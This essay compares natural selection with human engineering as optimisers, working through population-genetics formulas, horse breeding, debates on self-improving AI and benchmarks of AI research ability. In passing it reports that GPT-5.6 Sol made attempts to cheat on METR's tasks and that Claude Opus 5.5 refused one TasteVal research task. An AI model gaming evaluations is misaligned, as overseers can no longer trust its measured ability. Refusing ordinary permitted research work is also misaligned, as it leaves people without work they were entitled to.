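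A genome also does nothing without a cell to read it. Aliens who had only the DNA would not know how to build a human, and lizard DNA in a human egg would presumably not produce a lizard. The necessary length of a set of instructions depends on what reads them. A program that solves a system of linear equations takes one line in Octave, a language for mathematics, but many in plain Basic. Some of the information needed to specify a human is therefore in the egg, the womb and the chemistry of proteins, and is not counted in the length of the genome.

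One commenter replied that a complicated reader cannot supply a design. The video game Minecraft generates whole worlds from a short code called a seed. If you want a world with a useful feature that takes 100 bits to specify, you have to try about $2^{100}$ seeds to find one. Similarly, proteins fold in complicated ways, but random DNA makes useless proteins, so the design has to be in the DNA.

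That reasoning holds only if the system reading the information is not already adapted to the task. If Minecraft's programmers had filled the game with castles, almost any seed would produce a castle, because the design would already be in the game. Cells resemble that version of the game, since selection shaped them too. Another commenter observed, however, that the genome contains instructions for the machinery that reads it, while Word contains no instructions for building a computer. Organisms also take in information from their surroundings, so a brain can learn more in a lifetime than its genes could hold, much as a trained neural network can be far larger than the program that trained it.

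So 750 megabytes are enough to specify a human only if you already have a human egg in a womb. This weakens Malmesbury's argument more than it weakens the view that selection is ahead. Selection also produced the egg and the womb, so whatever they contribute counts toward its total, although what a person learns does not.

The shortness of genomes may even be a weakness. The physicist Stephen Wolfram writes on Wolfram Science that he always ended up using exhaustive or random searches instead of step-by-step improvement. He infers that selection can optimise a feature only if it is quite simple, and that this is largely why animals consist of separate organs. If he is right, organisms may be compact partly because selection could not have produced anything more elaborate.

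### Domestication as borrowed optimisation

Darwin summed up domestication by saying that "nature gives successive variations" and that people add them up in directions useful to themselves. *Comparison of Random Regression Models with Different Order Legendre Polynomials*, a study of racing Arabians, counts more than 400 breeds of horse. None of their breeders had to design a lung or a tendon, because natural selection had already produced both. The Australian Academy of Science's *Why evolution isn't perfect* points out that cheetahs cannot evolve to run faster if no gene variant for running faster exists, and the same limit applies to a breeder of racehorses.

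A dispute about horses and cheetahs shows how hard it is to measure what breeders added. In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, debated how suddenly it might arrive. Yudkowsky suggested that, until very late in history, an investor who cared only about running would have put money into better cheetahs rather than humans. Christiano replied that nobody was investing in better cheetahs, though he also said that humans are great at breeding animals.

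A commenter objected that horse breeders had been making this kind of investment for centuries. The commenter said that the quarter horse, an American breed of sprinter, could reach 55 mph, compared with about 60 for a cheetah, and, unlike a cheetah, can be ridden. Christiano replied that he had only meant that natural selection does not behave like a human investor. He doubted that anybody except racers needed a horse to sprint for 20 or 30 seconds, and later called horse breeding mostly a distraction. Somebody else thought that cavalry would have cared more about temperament and carrying capacity than about sprinting.

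The speeds depend heavily on what one measures. *Acinonyx jubatus-Inspired Quadruped Robotics* gives the cheetah's top speed as 29 metres per second (65 mph). *Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey* reports much lower speeds from data loggers on wild cheetahs, partly because the animals slow down towards the end of a chase to turn with their prey.

| Animal | Measurement | Speed (mph) |
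|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Peak in a short sprint | 65 |
| Cheetah | Fastest recorded while hunting | 42 |
| Quarter horse | Peak, which references disagree about | 44 to 55 |
| Quarter horse | Average over a quarter of a mile from a standing start (1996 record) | 43 |
| Zebra or onager | Rough estimate of peak | 43 |

On these figures, breeders have not produced a horse as fast as a sprinting cheetah. The horse's wild relatives are a more useful comparison. Zebras and onagers (Asian wild asses) reach about 43 mph without having been bred for racing, so most of the quarter horse's speed was there before breeding began. If the quarter horse's peak is 44 mph, centuries of breeding may have added almost nothing to the speed of the horse family, and if it is 55 mph, they added about a quarter.

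Breeding for racing did change horses. *Genome-Wide Analysis Reveals Selection for Important Traits in Domestic Horse Breeds* found the quarter horse's strongest sign of selection in a region of chromosome 18 associated with muscle and racing ability. By picking winners for generations, breeders changed the frequency of variants in that region without knowing it existed.

Domestication therefore supports the claim that natural selection has done more optimisation in total, although breeders can work quickly, as the mutation near *GSDMC* showed. It provides much less evidence about engineers, who do not have to start from an animal.

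### The argument from ancestry

Some people would credit natural selection with cars as well as horses, because it produced the human brains that produced cars. When Yudkowsky wrote in an essay that evolution had invented a freely rotating wheel only three times, a commenter answered that it had made plenty of wheels by first evolving graduate students. Another argued that if a snake gets no credit for evolving and using its rattle, an engineer deserves little for evolving and using her brain. One reply was that, by this logic, Einstein's mother must have been a remarkable physicist. Another was that neither the snake nor the engineer deserves credit for having the organ, but both might deserve some for using it well.

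The argument makes the comparison uninformative. If everything people make counts towards selection's total, that total includes the human total and can never be smaller. Even a self-copying butterfly built by engineers would count towards it. By the same reasoning, everything selection has done would count towards chemistry's total, because chemistry produced the first replicators. Whatever a superintelligence designed would also count as the work of the people who built it, and therefore as selection's.

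The commenter with the graduate students asked whether there was a non-arbitrary place to stop counting. One possibility is to look at how improvements spread. A wolf's longer legs spread only through its cubs, while a better engine spreads because people copy the drawings, even if its inventor has no children. Another is to include the human brain in the baseline and ask how likely people were to have cars before anybody did any engineering. Humans had modern brains for tens of thousands of years without producing a car, so nearly all of its optimisation would then be credited to design.

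Krakauer (2011) gives a further reason to separate natural selection from human designers. *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* treats selection as a process that moves information from the environment into the genome, at a rate limited by how well organisms can repair copying errors. Learning evolved, but it can bypass that limit because learned knowledge need not be stored in genes. Engineers, for example, learned about steel from furnaces and testing machines.

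The argument from ancestry makes selection part of the history of every car, but it does not make selection the car's designer.

### What the view predicts

If selection is far ahead, a designer of roughly human ability should often do better by using or adapting an organism than by starting from nothing. Bakers use yeast, for example, and drug companies get bacteria to make insulin. Biologists have removed the eyespots from a butterfly's wings by cutting out a single gene, *spalt*, and produced more and larger eyespots by cutting out another, *distal-less*. The butterflies grew the altered wings themselves, so the biologists didn't need to know how to build a wing.

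Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay argued that natural selection's method of random changes and repeated testing is worth trying when tests take few resources, or when engineers are struggling to find even a 1% improvement. Yudkowsky agreed that genetic algorithms, which imitate selection on a computer, can compete with people at adjusting a single shape to meet dozens of criteria, or at writing very short programs, but he thought they were terrible at designing anything larger.

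The prediction fails for fast travel over land, where engineers replaced the horse with an engine and wheels instead of improving it. It is most accurate for tasks that resemble what organisms already do, such as growing, fermenting sugar or making proteins. It also applies only to designers of about human ability. Someone could accept that breeding was the best way to get a faster mount in 1700 and still expect a superintelligent designer to make a better one from scratch.

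## The view that human design is the more powerful process

Yudkowsky accepts that some of natural selection's products are better than anything people can build. He argues in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that human design is still the more powerful process, because selection needed an extremely long time to produce them. He writes that nobody can calculate how efficient a human brain is, but selection is simple enough for biologists to calculate how slow it is. The calculation requires the chance that a useful mutation survives its first few generations and the time it then takes to reach *fixation*, when every member of the population carries it.

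### Why most useful mutations die out

Suppose a foal has a new mutation that gives its carriers, on average, 3% more offspring than other horses. The foal may still break a leg before it breeds. If it does breed, each of its foals has only an even chance of inheriting the mutation. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, explains how the geneticists R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane worked out in the 1920s the odds that such a mutation survives.

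On average, each copy of the mutation leaves $1+s$ copies in the next generation, where $s$ is the advantage, here 0.03. The actual number varies at random, and Fisher assumed that it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counting events that each have a small chance of happening. Under this assumption, a copy has a 36% chance of leaving no copies.

Let $\pi$ be the chance that the descendants of a single copy never die out. The number of its immediate copies whose own lines survive also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean $(1+s)\pi$. The line dies out if that number is zero, so

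$$1-\pi = e^{-(1+s)\pi}$$

When $\pi$ is small, $-\ln(1-\pi)$ is about $\pi + \pi^2/2$. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives

$$\pi + \frac{\pi^2}{2} \approx (1+s)\pi, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi \approx 2s$$

A mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, and even one with a 10% advantage dies out about four times in five.

The derivation assumes a small advantage and a large population of steady size, in which carriers are at first too rare to affect one another. It also assumes that the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, with a variance of about 1. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, prove for a broader class of models that the chance is $2s$ divided by this variance. If a few stallions father most of the foals, the variance is higher, and a variance of 4 would cut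 the 6% to 1.5%. The textbook chapter *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022) likewise treats $2s$ as a maximum that real populations almost never reach, so Yudkowsky's 6% errs in selection's favour.

### How long a mutation takes to spread

Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by $1+s$. At first, one individual in a population of $N$ carries the mutation, so the ratio is about 1 to $N$. When only one individual lacks it, the ratio is about $N$ to 1. The ratio therefore has to grow by a factor of $N^2$, and the number of generations $t$ is given by

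$$(1+s)^t = N^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

A mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. It takes only 875 in a population of 500,000, because the growth is exponential. The size of the advantage matters much more than the size of the population, since a mutation with a 1% advantage takes three times as long.

At eight years per generation, 768 generations of horses take about 6,000 years. The mutation near *GSDMC* that may have made horses easier to ride became common in about 600 years, or 75 generations. In that time, a 3% advantage would have multiplied the ratio of carriers to non-carriers only ninefold, so breeders must have given this mutation a much larger advantage.

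The formula assumes a constant advantage in a single, well-mixed population and ignores chance. *How Long Does It Take to Fix a Favorable Mutation* (2020) points out that this makes it inaccurate when a variant is very rare or nearly universal. Mutations that survive the first few generations have usually been lucky and multiplied faster than average. A more exact formula in *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* allows for this and gives about 620 generations instead of 768. The difference is too small to affect Yudkowsky's argument.

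Biologists originally calculated these times to defend selection. According to *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*, many naturalists in the early 20th century doubted that selection could spread anything fast enough to matter, and the calculations showed that it could. Several hundred generations is a short time in the history of life, but it is too long for an engineer to wait for a 3% improvement.

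### Parts that depend on each other

Complex adaptations take longer still. Suppose mutation *A* is useful on its own, while *B* gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that already have *A*. While 1% of animals carry *A*, the average advantage of *B* is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once every animal has *A*, that chance rises to 10%. A third mutation that depends on *B* is in turn unlikely to spread until *B* is common. If a hundred parts had to spread one after another, and each took a thousand generations, the full adaptation would take horses 800,000 years.

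Yudkowsky's essay is too strict in saying that *B* can begin to spread only after *A* has reached fixation. When half the animals have *A*, the average advantage of *B* is already 2.5%, and its chance of spreading is 5%. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says more cautiously that *A* has to become universal or at least common.

Sometimes even that is unnecessary. In *stochastic tunnelling*, the second mutation arises in a carrier of the first while the first is still rare, and the two then spread together. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* shows that this is how large populations get past a first mutation that is harmful on its own. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* finds the same for large populations of tumour cells. Tumour cells pass on their whole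 genome when they divide, but in horses sexual reproduction would often separate the two mutations before they could spread.

Many unrelated mutations can also spread at the same time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay criticised it on this point, comparing judging selection by a single gene to judging a nervous system by a dendrite, one branch of a nerve cell. The criticism is partly right. According to *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, mutations reach fixation one at a time only if useful ones arise at most about once every 100 generations, and many populations probably exceed that rate.

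But mutations that spread at the same time also interfere with each other. A useful mutation may arise on the same chromosome as a harmful one, or lose out to a better mutation in another individual. The chapter describes three laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in which many mutations became more common together and some then disappeared. Over 60,000 generations, the bacteria's fitness in those conditions increased by an average of 30%. Because of this interference, a population ten times as large does not adapt ten times as fast, and in theory the rate may rise only with the logarithm of the population size.

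So Yudkowsky's estimate for a single mutation is about right, but we cannot multiply it by the number of parts in an adaptation to find how long the adaptation took to evolve.

### What design adds

An engineer can go directly to a finished design, while natural selection can reach one only through a series of steps, most of which must be useful. Suppose that moving a car's engine from the back to the front requires changes to the frame, drive shaft, cooling, steering and suspension, and that a car with only some of these changes will not run. An engineer can draw all five changes before cutting any metal. If an organism needed five specific copying errors, each with a probability of one in 100 million, the chance of getting them all in one birth would be about one in $10^{40}$.

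Yudkowsky uses the wheel as an example. He credits evolution with three freely rotating wheels and names two, both molecular machines: the tail that drives some bacteria, and ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes ATP. He argues that animals lack wheels because they would have to grow them from tissue, and it is hard to think of a useful half-grown wheel. Another reason may be that wheels are much less useful without roads.

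Engineers can also learn a lot from one test. If a steel cable snaps under a load of 10 tonnes, an engineer can calculate that one twice as thick should hold about 40 tonnes, because it has four times the cross-sectional area. The engineer can then reject most possible cables without making them. To compare tendons of different thicknesses, natural selection would need animals with each thickness, and enough of them for differences in survival to outweigh luck.

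Human designers can also apply an idea from one problem to an unrelated one. A person who has looked at a beehive and a beaver's dam can design a dam with a honeycomb structure, but natural selection cannot copy features from one species to another in this way.

A good design also spreads more easily than a good gene. An investor who sees that a car factory is profitable can pay for ten more. Yudkowsky compares a gene to a Henry Ford who has to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 cars and repeat this until he has a million cars. That would take almost 1,400 rounds.

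A programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, which is good evidence that people can coordinate many changes at once. But the example exaggerates how much faster human design is than natural selection. The programmer starts with a programming language, a computer and methods that other people developed over decades. A hundred lines of code may also be much simpler than a hundred-part organ, which has to grow from a single cell and work at every stage. A fairer comparison for the organ would be the product of an entire industry, such as the car, which took decades to develop. That is still far less than the hundreds of thousands of years that selection might need.

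### How much faster

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two observers who have watched life evolve but have never seen intelligence argue about what the newly evolved humans might do. Skeptic supposes that brains might design things 50% faster than selection. Believer expects more like a thousand times faster, with people building whole complex machines within centuries. Skeptic finds this ridiculous, because selection has always needed enormous numbers of tests and brains have so far made only hand axes.

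Believer's explanation is that abstraction lets a brain examine a few possible designs and infer something about the rest. But even Believer is too cautious. The boldest prediction in the dialogue is that, a billion years later, more highly evolved brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in ten years, which human engineers already do routinely.

When a reader asked how the dialogue differed from a superficial analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was one, and said that if it proved anything, the debate would already be over. Another reader pointed out that the dialogue shows an unbelievable change is possible, but not that it is probable. Skeptic was wrong about humans, but a similar sceptic would have been right about many other new things. The dialogue is therefore more useful as a warning against extrapolating from the past than as evidence about a superintelligent designer.

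The factor of a thousand is plausible for the past. If selection takes several hundred thousand years to produce a complex adaptation, a process a thousand times faster would take several hundred years, and engineers have often needed less time than that.

### Designers that improve designers

Yudkowsky asks how fast a designer would progress if, unlike human engineers, it could improve its own ability to design. He compares this self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, which grows if each neutron releases more than one other neutron on average and dies away if each releases fewer than one.

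A simple model shows the difference. Let $I$ be a designer's ability, and suppose that improving it by one unit always takes the same amount of work. If something outside the designer does that work at a constant rate $c$, as selection did for the human brain, then

$$I(t) = I_0 + ct$$

If the designer improves itself, it works faster as its ability rises. Its rate of improvement is then $cI$ instead of $c$, which gives

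$$I(t) = I_0e^{ct}$$

The growth depends on improvements not getting harder. Suppose instead that each unit of ability takes twice as much work as the previous one, so the rate of improvement is $cI/2^I$. Self-improvement would then almost stop, because a designer with an ability of 20 would improve about 500 times more slowly than one with an ability of 10.

Yudkowsky looks for evidence in human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and use about a fifth of the body's energy. As brains became more efficient, selection could have shrunk them to save energy, but they grew. He infers that the benefits of additional thinking continued to outweigh the energy it used. There is also no sign in the fossils that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before.

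Yudkowsky uses the fixation formulas to answer the possible objection that selection for intelligence became stronger over time and concealed the growing difficulty. If later mutations had given only a tiny advantage, almost none would have survived, and the rest would have spread very slowly. So each successful mutation must still have given a fairly large advantage.

One weakness of the argument is that a mutation can greatly help its carrier to reproduce while barely improving its thinking. Yudkowsky gives the example of everyone wanting to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer. The evidence also comes from a single lineage, and he concedes that we can infer very little from brain sizes about how large the returns were. The evidence suggests that minds did not suddenly become much harder to improve on the way to human intelligence, but we can only guess whether that remains true far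 beyond it.

### Pope's objection

Some people predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities, because humans seem to have made one. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) explains humanity's leap differently. Pope thinks that human brains improved gradually and that the leap came when culture began to preserve what people learned.

Pope roughly estimates how much faster culture advances than genetic evolution. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it does so about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection updates the genome once. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster. The estimate treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection across a whole species, so the figure is little more than an illustration. Pope also overstates the contrast between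 humans and other animals, since many young animals learn by watching their parents.

The objection strengthens the claim that human design is faster than selection, but it weakens the case for extending that claim to designers that improve themselves. If the leap from genes to culture came from ending an enormous waste of learning, it can be repeated only where learning is being wasted on a similar scale. Pope argues that AI developers have no such waste, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than searching through millions of small ones. He still thinks progress could become very fast if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than the one from genes to culture.

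*Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that AIs improving AIs would closely resemble people teaching people. It suggests that many copies of a human-level researcher, running at computer speed, would accelerate progress by orders of magnitude. It also argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, everyone would have counted this as evidence against sudden leaps, so the leap that did happen must be evidence for them.

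That is correct, but Pope's explanation still reduces how much we can learn from the human leap. If a village becomes rich when a road first reaches it, we can conclude that sudden wealth is possible, but not that a second road would have the same effect.

Yudkowsky had already considered whether humanity's advantage over chimpanzees came from a one-time gain, such as the ability to share knowledge. He answered that humans may have captured only a small part of the possible gain, since they cannot copy a complete skill from one brain to another or make a thousand Einsteins, while an AI could copy itself. He also admitted that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. Human history therefore leaves open how much a self-improving designer would gain from better sharing.

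### Whether the arithmetic undercounts selection

Some critics object to treating selection as a slow algorithm at all. A computer algorithm measures only what its programmer specifies, whereas selection acts through every physical effect of a gene. A gene that thickens a horse's coat may also change its smell, its appetite and the parasites that live on it. These critics argue that a formula for one advantage in one trait leaves out most of what selection does.

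But in Charlesworth's account, the $s$ in the formula is the average number of successful offspring that a carrier leaves, minus one, so it combines the effects on every trait. If the thicker coat adds 5% to a horse's offspring and the extra parasites take away 2%, then $s$ is 3%. The effects on smell and appetite count in the same way. The times and probabilities above therefore already include every effect that matters to selection, whether or not anybody has noticed it.

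Selection can also be slower when each mutation has many effects, because a mutation that changes ten traits has more ways to do harm than one that changes two. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* finds that the more traits are under selection, the fewer mutations are beneficial and the longer a population waits for one, although each successful step tends to be larger. In the simulations in *Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model*, populations whose mutations affected fewer traits improved more slowly at first but reached a higher fitness in the long run.

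Selection does have the advantage raised in the objection, which is that it tests each variant in a whole living animal. This affects how well the result works in the wild, but not how quickly selection produces it.

### The head start

Yudkowsky expects any given improvement to be easier for engineers than for selection, but he also says that selection has "a significant head start". Whether people have overtaken it depends on how much faster they are and when they began. If human design is a thousand times faster, the roughly 400 years since people began to accumulate scientific knowledge equal 400,000 years of selection, a tiny part of life's 3.5 billion years. With Pope's factor of 100,000, they equal 40 million years. But at that rate, 50,000 years of human culture equal 5 billion years of selection, which would put people ahead.

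These figures are far too crude to show which process has achieved more, because they are based on the assumption that each produced improvement at a constant rate. One can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that human design is much faster and more flexible, and still believe that selection has achieved far more in total. Testing that belief requires an estimate of how much information selection can add to a genome in each generation.

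## The view that no single scale fits all optimisers

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AI agents, argues that there are different types of optimisation, and that no type is more powerful than another overall. Wyeth thinks it is a mistake to treat optimisation power as an amount, as people do when they say that natural selection is ahead of human designers or behind them.

### Birds and planes

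Natural selection produced birds and mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, while people produced planes and batteries. Wyeth thinks neither birds nor planes are really better, because they are radically different sorts of thing, and takes the same view of mitochondria and batteries. A plane can carry 300 people across an ocean, but it cannot land on a twig, live on insects or lay an egg.

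Wyeth traces the difference to how the two processes work. Natural selection tests whole organisms in parallel and has accumulated an enormous number of tiny improvements, which make organisms good at many things at once. Engineers look for designs that work for reasons they can explain, and preferably prove. They also adjust details by trial and error, but they can consider only a limited number of details and measures at a time.

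Wyeth suspects that natural selection already exploits many deep mathematical truths in repairing DNA, shaping wings and wiring brains, and that people might need thousands of years to work out some of them on paper. But once people understand a principle, they can deliberately scale it up.

The argument shows that nobody can combine speed, load, agility and self-repair into an overall verdict on birds and planes without deciding how much each one counts. One can still be better than the other at a particular job, and Wyeth accepts that planes are faster and carry more.

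The two types are also less separate than the examples suggest. Wyeth points out that attempts to build an intelligent machine purely from logic or probability have failed, while training large networks to predict text has been much more successful. Such training makes a vast number of small adjustments that nobody fully understands, so it may resemble selection more than engineering. People therefore already have a selection-like design method, and a superintelligent designer could presumably use both types. It might also compare far more measures at once than a person can.

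### A feat for one agent and routine for another

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined two optimisers that search a landscape for high ground. One can only walk uphill, so it finds the top of a single hill but gets stuck on a low peak in a mountain range. The other can find the highest peak in the range. If the two landscapes are the same size, a random draw is equally unlikely to hit either summit, so both successes get the same number of bits. But the commenter thought the second optimiser was clearly more powerful.

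Yudkowsky replied that how hard a search is depends on who is searching. A mind far beyond the human level might find chess pointless, because a simple program could solve it. He added that researchers had recently written a program that plays checkers perfectly, so by the commenter's reasoning, checkers would now seem to require no optimisation power, just as water needs none to run downhill.

Yudkowsky does not accept that conclusion. He counts the checkers program as an optimiser, and as the most powerful one possible for that game, though not necessarily the most efficient. The bit count is consistent with his view because it depends only on the result. But this makes it a poor way to rank agents, since a superintelligence could score no higher at checkers than a program that can do nothing else. The bit count would also give a person and the program the same score for perfect play, although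 this would be an astonishing feat for the person and is routine for the program.

The higher-scoring task can even be the easier one. Another commenter pointed out that writing 10 million identical binary digits scores 9,999,999 bits, because only two strings qualify. Writing 10 million digits that encode a pleasant song scores fewer bits, but most people would find it much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task is easy only for a mind that sees the short rule behind it.

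His answer defends the bit count well as a description of results. But he concedes that difficulty depends on the agent, and we need to know about difficulty to predict what an agent could do next. A contributor to *what does optimization mean again* reaches a similar position, accepting that Yudkowsky's definition basically makes sense but rejecting the picture of optimisation as random search that inspired it. Gradient descent, which improves a solution through repeated small steps in the most helpful direction, can fail badly on one problem and succeed surprisingly fast on another, depending on how well it suits the problem.

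### Ceilings and new options

Easy tasks cannot distinguish between strong agents. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not come up heads on its next toss. The coin would come up tails half the time anyway, so the AI can score at most one bit. Even if it vaporised the coin and surrounded a star with machinery to power endless checks that the coin was gone, it would score about the same as somebody who put the coin in a drawer.

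Practical tests have ceilings too. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) notes that about 6% of the labels in part of ImageNet, a collection of pictures for testing image recognition, are wrong or ambiguous, so differences above a certain score reflect errors in the test. *Automating AI Research* also reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of software repair, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

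Harder tasks can raise the highest level of ability a test can measure, but measurements near that limit may be very uncertain. The evaluator METR (2026) estimates how long a software task an AI model can complete, measured in human working time. For OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the estimate depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports one estimate of 71 hours, which leaves out data from several long tasks. Its uncertainty range runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of work.

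A different problem arises when one agent has options that another lacks. Suppose a workshop builds the fastest of 1,000 equally likely bicycles and scores 10 bits. Somebody then invents the motorcycle, which adds 1,000 equally likely designs, all of them faster. The same bicycle now ranks 1,001st of 2,000 designs and scores only 1 bit.

If we keep the old list, motorcycles have a probability of zero, so every motorcycle scores an infinite number of bits and the formula cannot distinguish a good one from a bad one. A much more capable designer would probably cause this problem often, since we would expect it to produce new kinds of design.

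An optimiser can gain new options without gaining ability. One commenter imagined a very foolish person who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. This person can then achieve far more than Einstein, but nobody would call them more intelligent.

Exploring unusual solutions may not help an agent much. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) tests the hypothesis that AI agents explore solutions far from those people try, but struggle to make the exploration useful. Over repeated attempts at machine-learning problems, both people and AI agents performed better while their scores on an automated measure of creativity fell. The study found no reliable association between creativity and performance.

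### How the choice of tasks changes the ranking

The ranking of two agents can reverse when their task changes, even if neither agent gets better or worse. Suppose one delivery firm uses vans and another uses mules. The van firm is much faster on roads, but the mule firm is faster on mountain paths, where the van drivers have to carry parcels on foot over several trips.

| Delivery round | Van firm | Mule firm |
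|---|---|---|
| Town | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Villages on a road | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Mountain hut | 12 hours | 5 hours |
| Total | 15 hours | 16 hours |

The van firm is slightly faster overall. If a second, equally remote hut replaces the villages, the van firm takes 25 hours and the mule firm takes 14. Such reversals are impossible only when one firm is at least as fast as the other on every round.

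The size of the lead also depends on the method of averaging. In the original set, the van firm is 7% faster by total time but 80% faster by the *geometric mean*, which is found by taking the ratio of the two firms' times on each round, multiplying the three ratios and taking the cube root. The geometric mean gives a fourfold speed advantage the same weight on a short round as on a long one.

AI agents are similarly uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involve launching it, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. An average success rate therefore depends on how much of each kind of work a laboratory does.

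The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index of capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The index may still rank models correctly, but an employer can't tell from a high rank whether a model can do a particular job.

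### When one number might be enough

The best defence of a single scale comes from a sceptical commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, an online discussion of how Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, approached AI forecasting. One forecasting method drew on disputed estimates that human artefacts differ from natural ones by about the same factor in many domains. The commenter calls this a "crazy argument" with very little support, but describes a theory that would make it believable.

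If two optimisers are both far from the best possible design, and the number of possible designs is enormous, their methods might matter less than how much of the search space each has effectively covered. An engineer who rules out a thousand designs with one calculation has effectively covered them without building any. On a measure that both optimisers were trying to improve, the gap between them would then depend mainly on the difference in coverage, and would be about the same in every domain.

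A simple model shows what this requires. Treat an optimiser as drawing $n$ designs at random and keeping the best. Suppose that the share of designs with a performance of at least $v$ falls in proportion to $v^{-a}$, where a larger $a$ means that good designs are rarer. The best of $n$ designs then has a performance roughly proportional to $n^{1/a}$, so for two optimisers

$$\frac{v_1}{v_2} \approx \left(\frac{n_1}{n_2}\right)^{1/a}$$

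For the RNA molecules that Carothers and colleagues studied, binding ten times as tightly was about a thousand times rarer, which corresponds to $a = 3$. An optimiser that covered a million times as many of these molecules as another would find one that binds about 100 times as tightly. The factor of 100 would be the same whether the weaker optimiser had covered a thousand molecules or a billion.

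But if $a$ were 6 in another domain, the same difference in coverage would produce only a tenfold gap. In this model, the gap is constant only if good designs become rarer at a similar rate in every domain, and nobody has shown that they do.

The model also shows why both optimisers must be far from the optimum. If performance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of 1,000 draws averages about 0.999 and the best of a million averages about 0.999999, so the second optimiser gains only about 0.001 from a thousand times as many draws.

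Under the theory, two optimisers can be compared only on a measure that both were optimising. This rules out many comparisons, such as whether a horse or a truck is better at copying itself. It also means that Wyeth's example of birds and planes doesn't refute the theory, because natural selection and engineers were mostly improving different things.

The commenter suggests that testing the claim of a constant gap would require a fixed rule for choosing the measures, which other people could apply without relying on the original authors' intuitions. Otherwise, researchers could make the gap look constant by choosing convenient measures. They would also need more precise estimates and more artefacts to compare.

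Another test is to repeat the comparison with artefacts from 1950 or 2000. The gap might differ between dates, but at each date it should be about the same in every domain. The theory would be wrong if, for example, machines were 1,000 times worse than organisms at two tasks in 1950, but by 2000 were ten times worse at one and 500 times worse at the other.

Applying the result to AI would need a further argument. The commenter asks why one should compare brains and artificial neural networks by size rather than by the amount of computation each uses to learn. The commenter also thinks Open Philanthropy was probably right not to do all this work, because few people could do it and many of them had more important work. That may excuse the lack of tests, but it is still a hypothesis that a single scale fits both selection and engineering.

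### The cost of reaching the same result

A more modest approach is to choose one result and compare the resources different agents use to reach it. This requires no list of possible designs and no judgement about how much better one result is than another. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* proposes a related idea, in which a fixed reference agent serves as the "measuring stick" for the others.

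The *TasteVal* benchmark (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses human experts as the main reference point for AI models doing AI research. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same AI coding agent always writes the code and runs the experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

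Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the reference. A model's *compute multiplier* is the chip time the expert needed to reach the lower of their two final scores, divided by the chip time the model needed. They count the lower-scoring attempt as having used its whole budget. For example, if the expert had a budget of 40 hours and the model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

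The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average compute multiplier of 2.3. It refused one of the tasks, but scoring the experts and all the models on the other seven gives almost the same result, 2.25. The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average over six attempts at each task against the best attempt by any expert.

The 2.3 figure applies only to chip time. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary, so the model was about 32 times cheaper per attempt. Its final scores were only 14% higher than the experts', measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. An attempt with these average figures would match the expert after about 17 hours and spend the other 23 hours gaining that 14%.

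Different measures can also rank models differently. In one test, Opus 5.0, an earlier model, ran with a set-up that made it think for longer between experiments. It got higher final scores than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower compute multiplier. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this reversal may be due to chance.

The choice of measure has a clearer effect on the apparent rate of progress. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. In the same experiments, their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

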